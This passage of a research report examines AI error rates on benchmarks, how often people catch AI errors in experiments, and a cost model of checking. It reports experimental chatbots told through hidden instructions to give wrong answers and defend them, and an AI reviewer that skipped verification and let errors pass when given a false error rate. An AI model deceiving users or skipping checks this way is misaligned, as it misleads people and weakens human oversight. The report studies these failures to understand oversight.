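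That ranking, the Intelligence Index, now weights accuracy on AA-Omniscience at 10% and avoiding hallucination at 5%. This is close to what Kalai and colleagues asked for, a penalty for wrong answers inside a benchmark that developers already compete on. It is impossible to tell from the scores whether the scoring changed how Google trains its models. The rates of OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models show that a developer can still reach the top of the ranking with a model that often guesses.

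### Why these are not everyday error rates

Fable 5.2's 12% error rate on this test does not measure how often it is wrong in ordinary use. Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert in the field could answer, and version 1.1 removed many that models had mastered. Most people ask easier questions. The test also forbids searching, while a chatbot with a search tool can look up facts such as the heating value of coal coke.

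Other differences have the opposite effect. In the test, the model is told that abstaining is better than being wrong. Few users include that in their requests, so a model may guess more readily at work than it does in the test. Each test question also covers only one fact, and the error rate per statement can be much lower than the share of documents that contain an error. If a report contains 50 factual statements, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 39% of such reports will contain at least one error.

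Models that can search still need knowledge of their own. In its launch post, Artificial Analysis gives the example of a question about MCP (Model Context Protocol), a way of connecting models to tools. A model that does not know the term might search for "Multi Client Persistence" and retrieve irrelevant documents. The user would then receive an answer with sources, but it would be based on the wrong search.

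Faults in the tests also matter more as models improve. If 2% of a test's reference answers were wrong, they could account for up to a thirtieth of the apparent failures of a model that fails 60% of the questions, and up to a tenth for a model that fails 20%. Artificial Analysis corrected some questions for version 1.1, which suggests that the first version had a few faults.

### Error rates by type of work

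In tests of longer work, the error rate depends heavily on the denominator. The table gives the rules for six tests that Artificial Analysis runs. An "attempt" is one complete run at a task.

| Work | Denominator | What costs the model credit | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall (AA-Omniscience v1.1) | 3,000 questions, one attempt each | A wrong answer | One AI model with the reference answer |
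| Long professional documents (GDP.pdf) | 100 tasks, five attempts each | Missing any criterion | One AI model, without the document |
| Legal work (Harvey LAB-AA v1.1) | 120 tasks | Missing any criterion, or any material hallucination | Three AI models |
| Medical records (MLCR-AA) | 60 questions, three attempts each | An incomplete answer, or a claim that contradicts the record | Majority of three AI models |
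| Office software (AutomationBench-AA) | 657 tasks, one attempt each | Unmet objectives; breaking a safeguard forfeits all credit | Automatic checks |
| Computer tasks in a terminal (Terminal-Bench 4.0) | 66 tasks, three attempts each | Failing any test | Automatic tests |

GDP.pdf is the closest of these to everyday reading work. The data company Surge AI created it from 4,592 pages of real documents, with tables, footnotes and exclusions. Experts wrote 1,275 criteria, about 13 per task, and an attempt passes only if the answer meets all the criteria for its task. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra passed 33.2% of the time and Claude Fable 5.1 26.2%. The best result in November was almost the same, with Gemini 4 Neon scoring 33.4% at high effort. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) describes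 this as "in line with the highest scores measured". The same model scored 28.0% at a higher effort setting.

The best models fail about two thirds of these tasks, which sounds much worse than 12%. The strict rule explains a good part of the difference. A model with an independent 92% chance of meeting each of 13 criteria would meet all of them about a third of the time. Failures probably cluster in the harder documents, though, which would put the average success rate per criterion below 92%. With only 100 tasks, a gap of a few points between two models is weak evidence that one is better.

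A task can also fail without a hallucination, because an answer that leaves out one required detail fails even if every sentence in it is true. Conversely, a false statement that no criterion covers may go unpenalized, because the grading model receives the answer and one criterion at a time but never the document.

Harvey LAB-AA, which uses tasks from the legal AI company Harvey, addresses this second problem. Its graders compare each piece of legal work with the source documents, and one material hallucination cancels all credit for the task, even when the work meets every criterion. The medical test applies a similar rule to long, fragmented patient records of the kind that insurers review. An answer must be complete and must not contradict the record. Both tests come closer than a recall test to measuring the errors that would matter to a professional, though AI models do the grading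 in both.

Summaries need a different measure, because the model is given the facts and can go wrong by adding to them or changing them. The factuality section of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) covers one such measure, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model leaderboard, as well as AA-Omniscience. A model could do well on one and badly on the other, since staying faithful to a supplied text requires little stored knowledge.

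Models still often fail at long agent tasks, which take many steps with software tools. At high effort, Gemini 4 Carbon completed 64% of the Terminal-Bench 4.0 tasks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). On FrontierCode 1.1, which tests whether the maintainers of a software project would accept a model's changes, it scored 51%, while Claude Opus 5.5 led with 56%. These failures include unfinished work, which doesn't mislead people who can see that it is unfinished. AutomationBench-AA distinguishes incomplete work from damage by giving half credit to a model that completes half of its objectives, but no credit to one that breaks something it should have left alone.

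A single success rate also doesn't show how consistent a model is. In AA-AnalystAgent, a test of 80 data analysis tasks, Artificial Analysis uses a measure that gives credit for a task only if the model is right in all five attempts. A model with a 90% chance of being right on each attempt would be right on all five only 59% of the time if the attempts were independent. A user who gets one good result on a task has learned less about the model's next attempt than it may seem.

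### Are the remaining errors harder to spot?

Many people worry that as models improve, their remaining errors become harder to notice. Yona and colleagues' view that models have improved mostly by storing more facts supports this worry. The history of AA-Omniscience also supports it, because models mastered enough of the original questions that the firm had to remove some, and the remaining questions are about things few people know.

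But an error that is hard to notice can still be easy to check. Hardly any reader would notice that 28.0 is the wrong heating value for coal coke, but the right value is in a published source, and finding it takes searching more than expertise. Errors in agent tasks with a good set of tests are even easier to check, because a failed test is obvious even when the mistake that caused it is subtle.

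Omissions may be the more serious problem. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA, one of the firm's software tests, because it was more likely to leave out key facts. A reader can check every sentence of such an answer and find nothing false. This result comes from one model on one test, so it does not show a general trend towards omissions.

None of these benchmarks measures how noticeable an error is. Their graders have a reference answer, a list of criteria or a set of tests, which people at work usually lack. To measure how noticeable errors are, researchers would have to give similar readers the output of an older and a newer model on the same tasks, with the same time and sources, and compare the detection rates. They would also have to use errors the models made, since errors planted by experimenters do not change as models improve. A change in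 the detection rate could matter as much as the fall in the error rate, since the escape rate depends on both.

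## How often people catch the errors

In experiments that directly measure how often people catch an AI system's errors, participants accept most of its wrong answers, even when they are doctors or radiologists. These experiments show that people are easily misled. However, they contain far more errors than a good model makes in ordinary work, so they do not give the detection rate s for a lawyer or a programmer using a current model.

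### Puzzles with an unreliable chatbot

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), a Wharton School preprint, describes three experiments with 1,372 people in total. Shaw and Nave registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants answered seven puzzles of a kind that tempts people into a quick wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10.

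In the first experiment, 121 people worked on puzzles alone and 238 could consult a chatbot, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, next to each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one at random, always with a short explanation. About half of its answers were wrong.

People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to it solved 71.0% when it was right, about 25 points more, and 31.5% when it was wrong, about 14 points fewer (the abstract gives 15). These averages include the puzzles for which participants never opened the chatbot, nearly half of the total. When participants consulted it, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

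Participants overrode the remaining 20.2% of wrong answers, which is the experiment's closest measure of a detection rate. But this figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because some people who followed a wrong answer would have reached it without help. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway, and people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Assuming the chatbot affected only the puzzles for which people opened it, a wrong answer lowered their accuracy on those puzzles by about 27 percentage points.

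Shaw and Nave define "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands part of a task to a tool, such as a calculator, but keeps control of the reasoning. Across the three experiments, when participants consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed its answer 73.2% of the time. They rejected its answer and found the right one 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but were still wrong 7.1% of the time.

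The preprint counts the 73.2% as surrender and the 19.7% as offloading. This is a rough measure of scrutiny, because the data show that people followed wrong answers but not how hard they thought first. Someone who works on a puzzle for two minutes, fails to find the flaw in the chatbot's explanation and then accepts its answer is also counted as surrendering.

Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. They rated their confidence at 77.0 out of 100 on average, compared with 65.3 for people working alone, and those who received more wrong answers from the chatbot were not significantly less confident. In the third experiment, people rated their confidence after each puzzle, and their ratings did not differ between puzzles where the chatbot was right and puzzles where it was wrong. Still, the answers they felt surer of were somewhat more likely to be right.

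Even this chatbot helped on average. People with access to it solved about 51% of the puzzles, compared with 46% for those without. If they kept using it the same way, access would help until the chatbot was wrong about 64% of the time. So following the chatbot most of the time can improve results overall, even though following a wrong answer is overreliance.

### Time pressure, pay and feedback

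In the second experiment, 228 people had 30 seconds for each puzzle and another 257 had no time limit. Everyone had the chatbot except on one randomly chosen puzzle. On that puzzle, the time limit reduced accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Among people who consulted the chatbot at least twice, a correct chatbot offset much of the effect of the time limit. Under time pressure, these people solved 71.3% of the puzzles when the chatbot was right, but only 12.1% when it was wrong.

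People with a time limit seemed unable to tell good answers from bad. They followed 72.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers and 67.4% of its right ones. People without a limit followed 74.6% of the wrong answers and 80.3% of the right ones. The difference between the two groups was not statistically reliable, so it is unclear whether time pressure made people less selective.

In the third experiment, 238 of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They overrode 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the comparison group. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, 92.2% compared with 87.6%. They had therefore become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, rather than more suspicious of the chatbot in general.

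The paid group still did worse when the chatbot was wrong (45.5% of puzzles solved) than without a chatbot (64.2%). Shaw and Nave always combined pay with feedback, so the experiment cannot show which of them helped. People at work may have a good reason to be accurate, but they seldom find out within seconds that they have accepted an error.

These puzzles require reasoning, with nothing to look up, and the online participants were told not to use outside help. The results therefore provide little evidence about how often people catch errors when they can open a source and compare it with the model's claim.

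### Longer tasks

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, studied work closer to everyday use. They asked 77 people, mostly students, to do three kinds of task with a GPT-4 chatbot, with 15 minutes for each:

- In a survival quiz, participants ranked 15 items by their usefulness on the moon or in a desert. The chatbot defended a wrong ranking.
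- For a summary of a 700-word scientific article, the chatbot's version contained 11 altered facts, which participants could find by reading the article.
- For a trip to Copenhagen, the chatbot supplied 20 false details, such as wrong admission prices, which participants could look up online.

Liu and colleagues used a browser extension to record clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting, then looked for behaviour that went with a high or low share of planted errors in the finished work. In the trip task, participants who relied heavily on the chatbot often pasted text five or six times a minute, usually whole paragraphs, and did not edit it. Those who relied on it less pasted one to three times, often corrected what they had pasted, and tended to read the task carefully before asking the chatbot anything.

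Some of the heavy users had doubts during the quiz. They paused, typed and deleted questions, and then asked the chatbot to justify its answers. But the chatbot had hidden instructions to stand by its errors, and one participant reported that "it convinced me". Asking the model that made the mistake is not verification. A current model might have admitted the error when challenged, so this part of the experiment may have been harder on users than ordinary use.

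The study links behaviour to overreliance but does not clearly show how often people notice errors. For the summary and trip tasks, it measured the share of planted errors that remained in the final text. A participant who left a false detail out of the summary to save space would therefore have avoided the error without noticing it. The links between behaviour and overreliance are also correlations from a small sample, and participants may have copied whole paragraphs as much because of a deadline as because they trusted the text.

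*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research relevant to how people handle false answers from chatbots that an organisation offers to its customers, patients or employees, such as an airline's assistant. It distinguishes whether the user suspects that a false answer needs checking, whether they check it against another source, and whether they act on it. A person can suspect an error and still rely on the answer, or reject a false answer without having identified what was wrong with it.

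All 18 studies in Blanchard and colleagues' main table examine whether people relied on the output, but only six examine verification and two examine scepticism. Few of the studies used a real organisation's chatbot. Blanchard and colleagues also found no study that varied the subject matter to test whether people check some kinds of claim, such as prices or medical advice, more carefully than others. The research therefore provides much better evidence that people miss errors than of why they miss them. People may never have suspected anything, or they may have checked and found nothing.

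### Doctors with AI training

Doctors can check a model's advice against their own expertise. Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 for *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to critically evaluate a model's output. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as the usual medical references.

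Half of the doctors received the model's recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT. Three physicians who did not know which group each doctor was in scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

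The doctors who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those whose recommendations included errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval about 8 to 20). The doctors' first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. Only three of the six recommendations in the second group contained errors, so the loss was probably concentrated in those cases. If scores on the other three were unaffected, scores on the faulty ones were about 28 points lower.

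Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information from any source would have had this effect. Both groups received advice from ChatGPT, so the trial compares good advice with bad and cannot show that doctors defer to a machine in particular. Testing this would require another group of doctors who receive the same wrong recommendations but believe they come from a human specialist. If those doctors lost fewer points, the label "AI" would account for the difference, but if they lost just as many, the trial would have measured how doctors respond to misleading advice in general.

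*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment of this type. Researchers gave physicians the same incorrect advice but attributed it to an AI system for some and to a human expert for others. The advice reduced diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. This supports the objection, at least regarding the label. It is less reassuring in practice, because a doctor may consult a model many times a day and a specialist only occasionally.

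Two more comparison groups would help to interpret the 14-point gap. Doctors given no recommendations would show how much of the gap comes from harm done by bad advice and how much from help the other group received. Harm is plausible, since *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI support lowered accuracy below its baseline. The second group would be doctors who had not taken the course because, as Sánchez points out, the trial shows that training did not prevent the effect but not whether training reduced it.

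### Errors that the model made by itself

A doctor who agrees with a model's wrong diagnosis may have reached it independently. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often this happens. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An assistant that used GPT-4o and a library of clinical guidelines listened to each conversation and suggested diagnoses. The doctor saw the suggestions in 140 consultations, and in the other 120 the system recorded but did not show them.

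The researchers planted no errors in the assistant's suggestions, but they chose difficult cases, and its main suggestion was wrong in 51 of the 140 consultations where doctors could see it. In 29 of those 51 (57%), the doctor's first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion. In the 47 consultations where the suggestion was wrong but hidden from the doctor, the doctor's diagnosis still matched it 19 times (40%). The 43% of visible wrong suggestions that doctors did not match is therefore not a detection rate, because doctors often gave a different diagnosis without seeing the suggestion.

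Seeing a wrong suggestion seems to have raised the rate of agreement by about 17 percentage points, far less than one might infer from the 57%. Even that increase is uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 3 points to a rise of 37. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, a company that makes the assistant.

The 40% matters for anyone who relies on a human check because it means the doctor's check was not independent of the model. In this study, the two often failed on the same cases and in the same way, because the same symptoms misled both. Part of what looks like deference to the model is a shared mistake, and making doctors more suspicious of AI would not remove it.

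Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, also studied errors a model made by itself. They asked 28 physicians to each diagnose five cases of rare blood diseases, first alone and then with ten suggestions from OpenAI's o1. Less experienced physicians improved significantly, while specialists did not. When the model's list didn't include the correct diagnosis, the physicians often failed to improve or got worse.

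### Earlier experiments with professionals

Concern about experts following wrong AI advice does not depend on language models. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with the help of what they believed was a new AI product. In reality the researchers had written the suggestions. The first ten were always correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez gives the results by experience:

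| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. They knew the readings would not affect any patient, which may have made them less careful.

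People can also make errors of omission, missing something because an AI system failed to flag it. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. The study was small, however, and its designers deliberately included many AI errors.

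In 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues studied the same question in business work by comparing Boston Consulting Group consultants who used GPT-4 with those who didn't. On tasks that suited the model, consultants who used it did better work. Other consultants were given a task chosen because the model tended to get it wrong, and those who used the model were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those who worked without it. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and newer models may no longer find the task difficult. The experiment is still useful because the model improved results on some tasks and worsened them on another that may have looked similar to the consultants.

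### Do people improve on the model?

So far, any error that gets through has counted as a failure. An organisation deciding whether to have people check a model's output also needs to know whether checking improves it. It may not, because people sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one.

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six cases drawn from real patients. Half could use GPT-4 in addition to conventional references, and the rest had only the references. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 by itself scored 92%.

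The physicians may have ignored good advice, but the trial did not measure this, and there are other explanations. The researchers gave the model each complete case with a prompt they had refined in advance, while the physicians wrote their own questions. Fourteen of the 50 physicians had used ChatGPT once or never. The scoring also gave points for listing the findings for and against each diagnosis, which may favour a model that writes long, complete answers. The 92% comes from only three runs through the six cases.

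Newer studies have mixed results. In the Spanish study, seeing the assistant's suggestions raised the share of consultations in which one of the doctor's top three diagnoses was right from 62.3% to 74.6%. Doctors with the assistant were not significantly more or less accurate than the assistant alone. Members of the public seem to benefit less from using a model. Blanchard and colleagues cite research by Bean and colleagues in which people used leading models to work out what was wrong with a patient and what to do about it. These participants did worse than the models alone and no better than people who used their usual resources.

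In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments on people working with many kinds of AI, most of it older than today's language models. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The effect size g is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

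The results depended on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that when people were better, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example from the same analysis, in which people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%.

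*AutoAnalysis*, an automated October 2026 update of this work, found similar results with far more data. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 across 1,955 effect sizes. Only 171 of the comparisons also tested the AI by itself, and in those the combination did worse, by 0.35, than whichever of the two did better alone. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, quoted in Medical Economics, found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform the AI alone.

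The results vary widely between tasks. The 2024 analysis found losses mainly in tasks that required a decision, and gains in tasks that involved creating content. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss disappeared when the researchers included only studies from 2022 and 2023. The 171 comparisons may also underrepresent work in which people contribute something the AI lacks, because experiments can test an AI by itself only on tasks it can fully complete.

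A small extension of the escape-rate formula shows how a checker can do harm. Let f be the share of correct outputs that the checker wrongly changes. If the checker also repairs every error found, then

final error rate = q(1 − s) + (1 − q)f

A person checking a model's output improves on it only if qs is greater than (1 − q)f, where q is the share of outputs that are wrong, s is the share of those errors the checker fixes, and f is the share of correct outputs the checker makes wrong. As the model gets better, there are fewer errors to fix and more correct outputs to spoil.

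When the paid participants in Shaw and Nave's third experiment consulted the chatbot, they replaced 37.1% of its wrong answers with the right one and rejected 7.8% of its right answers. At those rates, people using a chatbot that is wrong half of the time would reduce the error rate from 50% to about 35%. If the chatbot were wrong only 5% of the time, they would raise the error rate to about 11%. Their changes would reduce errors overall only if the chatbot were wrong more than about 17% of the time.

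This calculation assumes that people would treat a good chatbot as they treated a bad one, which is unlikely. It also assumes that they judge an answer by thinking about it rather than by checking it. Someone who changes an output only after finding evidence against it will have a much lower f. For example, a lawyer who opens the judgment before deleting a citation will rarely delete a correct one. The pooled results are therefore strong evidence against asking people to second-guess a better model from their own judgement, but weak evidence against verification.

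### Why planted errors do not give a detection rate

The table lists the figures closest to a detection rate in the experiments that allow one to be worked out.

| Experiment | Share of outputs that were wrong | Origin of the errors | Wrong outputs that people did not follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | About half | Planted | 20% |
| Shaw and Nave, with pay and feedback | About half | Planted | 42% |
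| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 40, after 10 correct ones | Planted | At least 20% to 46%, depending on experience |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | 51 of 140 | The model's own, on hard cases | 43% |

*Black Box Warning* cites a study from medical practice with a much higher catch rate, though it tested automatic readings of heart tracings, not language model output. Clinicians accepted about a quarter of the incorrect diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and presumably rejected the other three quarters. They could look at the tracing itself, and they were treating real patients. Some patients still received unnecessary treatment.

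Human detection rates range from 20% to 75%, so it makes little sense to treat any one figure as the general rate. If a model is wrong 5% of the time, people would miss errors in 4% of its outputs at the lowest rate and about 1.3% at the highest. Differences in the task, the available evidence and the stakes probably explain much of the range.

The frequency of errors can also affect s, even though s is a share of the faulty outputs only, because people change how they check according to what they have seen. A participant who catches two errors in the first five answers has good reason to examine the sixth closely, but someone who has read 200 sound answers does not. AHRQ, the US agency for health-care quality, warns that clinicians may become less vigilant if an AI rarely errs. Experiments with frequent errors could therefore overstate how well people catch rare ones.

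Other features of these experiments may have the opposite effect. Participants often have little time, no access to sources and nothing to lose. They are also used to chatbots that are right much more than half the time. Following such a chatbot on a difficult puzzle is usually sensible, but the researchers have designed the experiments so that this strategy fails.

Planted errors may also differ from natural ones. Researchers have to choose errors that are plausible but recognizably wrong, and a model's own mistakes need not be either. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their planted misinformation does not fully reproduce natural hallucinations. In the Spanish study, the model often made the same mistakes as doctors working without it, and an experimenter inventing errors could easily fail to reproduce that overlap. It is hard to say whether all these differences together make the published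 figures too high or too low.

Researchers plant errors because studying rare ones takes a lot of checking. Suppose a model is wrong 2% of the time and people check 1,000 of its outputs. About 20 will be faulty. If the checkers catch 16 of them, the estimated detection rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%. Narrowing it to 5 points either way would take about 250 faulty outputs. An experiment that plants errors in half of its outputs needs only 500 to get that many. With natural errors at 2%, it would need more than 12,000, and experts would have to recheck them all to find the errors the first checkers missed.

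## How checking changes as models improve

As a model makes fewer errors, its users have less reason to check its output. A sensible user will therefore spend less time checking and miss a larger share of the remaining errors. The work gets done faster, but over a wide range of error rates the finished product is no more accurate.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) applies search theory from the 1940s to AI drafts. Lijo imagines two analysts who receive the same AI-written brief, which would take 90 minutes to write by hand. One checks the draft against the companies' filings, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, accepts it and finishes in 6 minutes. The second analyst saves more time on the task itself, but someone will have to deal with the two wrong figures later.

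### How long a check is worth making

Suppose a checker spends V minutes on a draft. If the draft contains an error, the chance of finding it is

s(V) = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

where κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. With κ at 5 minutes, the checker finds 63% of errors in 5 minutes, 86% in 10 and 95% in 15.

An error that the checker finds costs R minutes to repair. An error that escapes costs c minutes later on, and c is larger than R. The model also makes these assumptions:

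- A draft contains at most one error that matters.
- The checker never mistakes a correct statement for an error, and every repair works.
- The checker knows the error rate q and minimises the total expected minutes, including c, even if somebody else will bear that cost.
- The checker decides on V in advance and reads the whole draft.

The expected cost of a check is then

V + q[s(V)·R + (1 − s(V))·c]

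An extra minute of checking costs one minute, and it may turn an expensive escaped error into a cheap repair. The expected saving from this starts at q(c − R)/κ minutes for each minute of checking and shrinks as the search goes on. If it is below one minute at the start, checking never pays. This gives a threshold error rate:

q† = κ/(c − R)

Above the threshold, the best checking time is κ·ln(q/q†). Substituting this time into the detection formula gives an escape rate of exactly q†, whatever the value of q. The checker stops when the chance that the draft holds an undiscovered error has fallen to q†, which takes longer with a worse model.

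In Lijo's example, checking an output takes 5 minutes (κ), repairing an error takes 10 minutes, and missing an error loses 600 minutes, or ten hours. Checking therefore saves time on average when the probability of an error is above 5/590, about 0.85%.

| Model's error rate | Best checking time | Share of errors found | Escape rate | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 min | 92% | 0.85% | 18.3 min |
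| 2% | 4.3 min | 58% | 0.85% | 9.5 min |
| 0.5% | 0 min | 0% | 0.5% | 3.0 min |

The total covers checking, repairs and the later consequences of missed errors. When the error rate falls from 10% to 2%, checking takes eight fewer minutes per draft, but the finished work has as many errors as before. Quality improves only once the error rate drops below the threshold at which checking stops. The checker keeps the total as low as possible by letting the detection rate fall from 92% to 58%, though a manager who saw that drop might suspect carelessness.

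Checking time depends on the logarithm of the error rate, so every tenfold fall in errors saves 11.5 minutes as long as the rate stays above the threshold. If the stakes are high enough, going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy saves as much checking time as going from 90% to 99%, although the earlier improvement looks far bigger on a leaderboard.

Above the threshold, the escape rate depends on how hard errors are to find. Halving κ, for instance with a tool that links each claim to its source, would halve the escape rate to 0.42%. The escape rate could rise if a better model's remaining errors are harder to find. If the error rate falls from 10% to 2% but κ doubles to 10 minutes, the threshold rises to 1.7% and twice as many faulty drafts escape as with the worse model. The total cost still falls, from 18.3 to 11.9 minutes.

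The escape rate stays exactly constant only under certain assumptions. If the checker stops at the first error found, Lijo calculates an escape rate of 0.77% for a model that is wrong 10% of the time and a slightly higher rate, 0.84%, for one that is wrong 2% of the time. The escape rate also changes as the model improves if the detection curve has a different shape.

Extra time also helps only if people check the right things. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing AI agents that wrote code. They ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, so more time on the same tests would presumably not have helped. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied substantially.

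### Believing the wrong error rate

Few people know how often their model is wrong. Suppose it errs 10% of the time, but a worker believes it errs 1% of the time. The worker checks each draft for about 50 seconds, instead of the 12 minutes they would spend if they knew the true rate, and 8.5% of the finished drafts are faulty instead of 0.85%. The worker looks faster, but once the time lost to missed errors is included, each draft takes an average of 33.5 minutes longer.

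Overestimating the error rate tenfold wastes much less time, about 7 minutes per draft, because unnecessary checking takes less time than errors that waste ten hours each. For someone unsure how reliable a model is, overestimating its error rate is therefore safer than underestimating it.

A better model can lead to worse work if its reputation improves faster than its accuracy. Suppose the error rate falls from 10% to 5%, but a user who had correctly estimated it at 10% now thinks it is 0.5%. That user stops checking, and the escape rate rises from 0.85% to 5%. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) derives a similar result from a different model, in which workers divide limited time among projects. In that model, a larger AI system always raises joint performance if workers judge the AI correctly. If they overrate it, a larger system lowers performance over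 some range because they withdraw too much effort. If they underrate it, performance still improves, but more slowly.

Experience does not reliably correct such beliefs. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments with chatbots that were always right, always wrong or right half the time. People learned to trust the accurate chatbots more than the inaccurate ones (67% of the time against 21%), but only when they received outside feedback on whether the advice was correct.

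*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites earlier research in which people rated a system as less accurate after it failed at an easy task than after it failed at a hard one. If today's models fail mostly at hard tasks, users may take those failures less seriously than they should.

*Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* describes an experiment with a simulated image-recognition tool. Raising the tool's accuracy made participants faster and more accurate overall, but also more likely to accept its false alarms, apparently because they had stopped looking closely at what it marked. Participants who overestimated a poor tool missed many of the targets it had failed to mark.

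### Proving that checking can stop

A worker can estimate the error rate only by checking drafts, and showing that a model is good enough to use unchecked requires checking many. If a model's true error rate were 0.85%, the chance that k drafts in a row were all correct would be (1 − 0.0085)^k, which falls below 5% at k = 352. So if a worker carefully audits 352 drafts and finds no errors, they can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below the 0.85% threshold. For a threshold q†, the number of error-free drafts needed is about 3/q†.

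Even a model with a low enough error rate will often fail this test. A model with an error rate of 0.5% would produce 352 correct drafts in a row only about 17% of the time, and a single error raises the number of drafts needed to about 560. The audits must also catch practically every error, since a quick check that finds only 58% of them would miss many faulty drafts. The result applies only to that kind of task and presumably only to that version of the model, so a small team whose supplier replaces the model every few months might never finish the test.

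### An experiment with an AI reviewer

Lijo tested parts of the theory using a language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, in place of a human checker. The model received short briefs with nine figures taken from three companies' quarterly filings. Each faulty brief had one planted wrong figure. The model could look up one figure at a time, and was told to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours (600 minutes). Checking all nine figures therefore counted as 27 minutes, which was worthwhile if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of briefs were faulty.

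When the instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose, but it nearly always checked everything or nothing. At a 2% error rate, three quarters of the reviews checked nothing. At 5%, 54% checked every figure, and from 10% up, all of them did. The theory predicts a gradual increase, but Lijo found one only in the average. The reviewer did the arithmetic in its instructions and largely ignored partial checks, although a single lookup would have caught about a third of the errors.

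Lijo then told the reviewer that 3% of the briefs were faulty when the true share was 30%. The reviewer looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. None did when the reviewer had the correct rate. Using the stated time values, the false belief saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but added 135 minutes for errors that the reviewer missed.

Another version of the instructions added a warning to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing. Whenever the model looked up a figure that exposed the error, it corrected the error, so every failure came from not looking up such a figure.

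The reviewer also examined 20 briefs by a cheaper model, Claude Haiku 5.5, without knowing how reliable that model was. It checked every figure and found nothing to correct, because Haiku had made no errors. Having Haiku write and Sonnet review took 3.2 times as long as using Sonnet alone, at 2.2 times the cost. Across the study, Haiku wrote 140 briefs without an error, more than the 67 needed to show that its error rate was below 4.5%. The review could have been skipped, but nobody could have known that before counting Haiku's errors.

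These results come from one AI model whose instructions gave explicit prices, which people rarely have. The experiment also could not test the constant escape rate, because nine lookups always found the error.

### Review time and productivity

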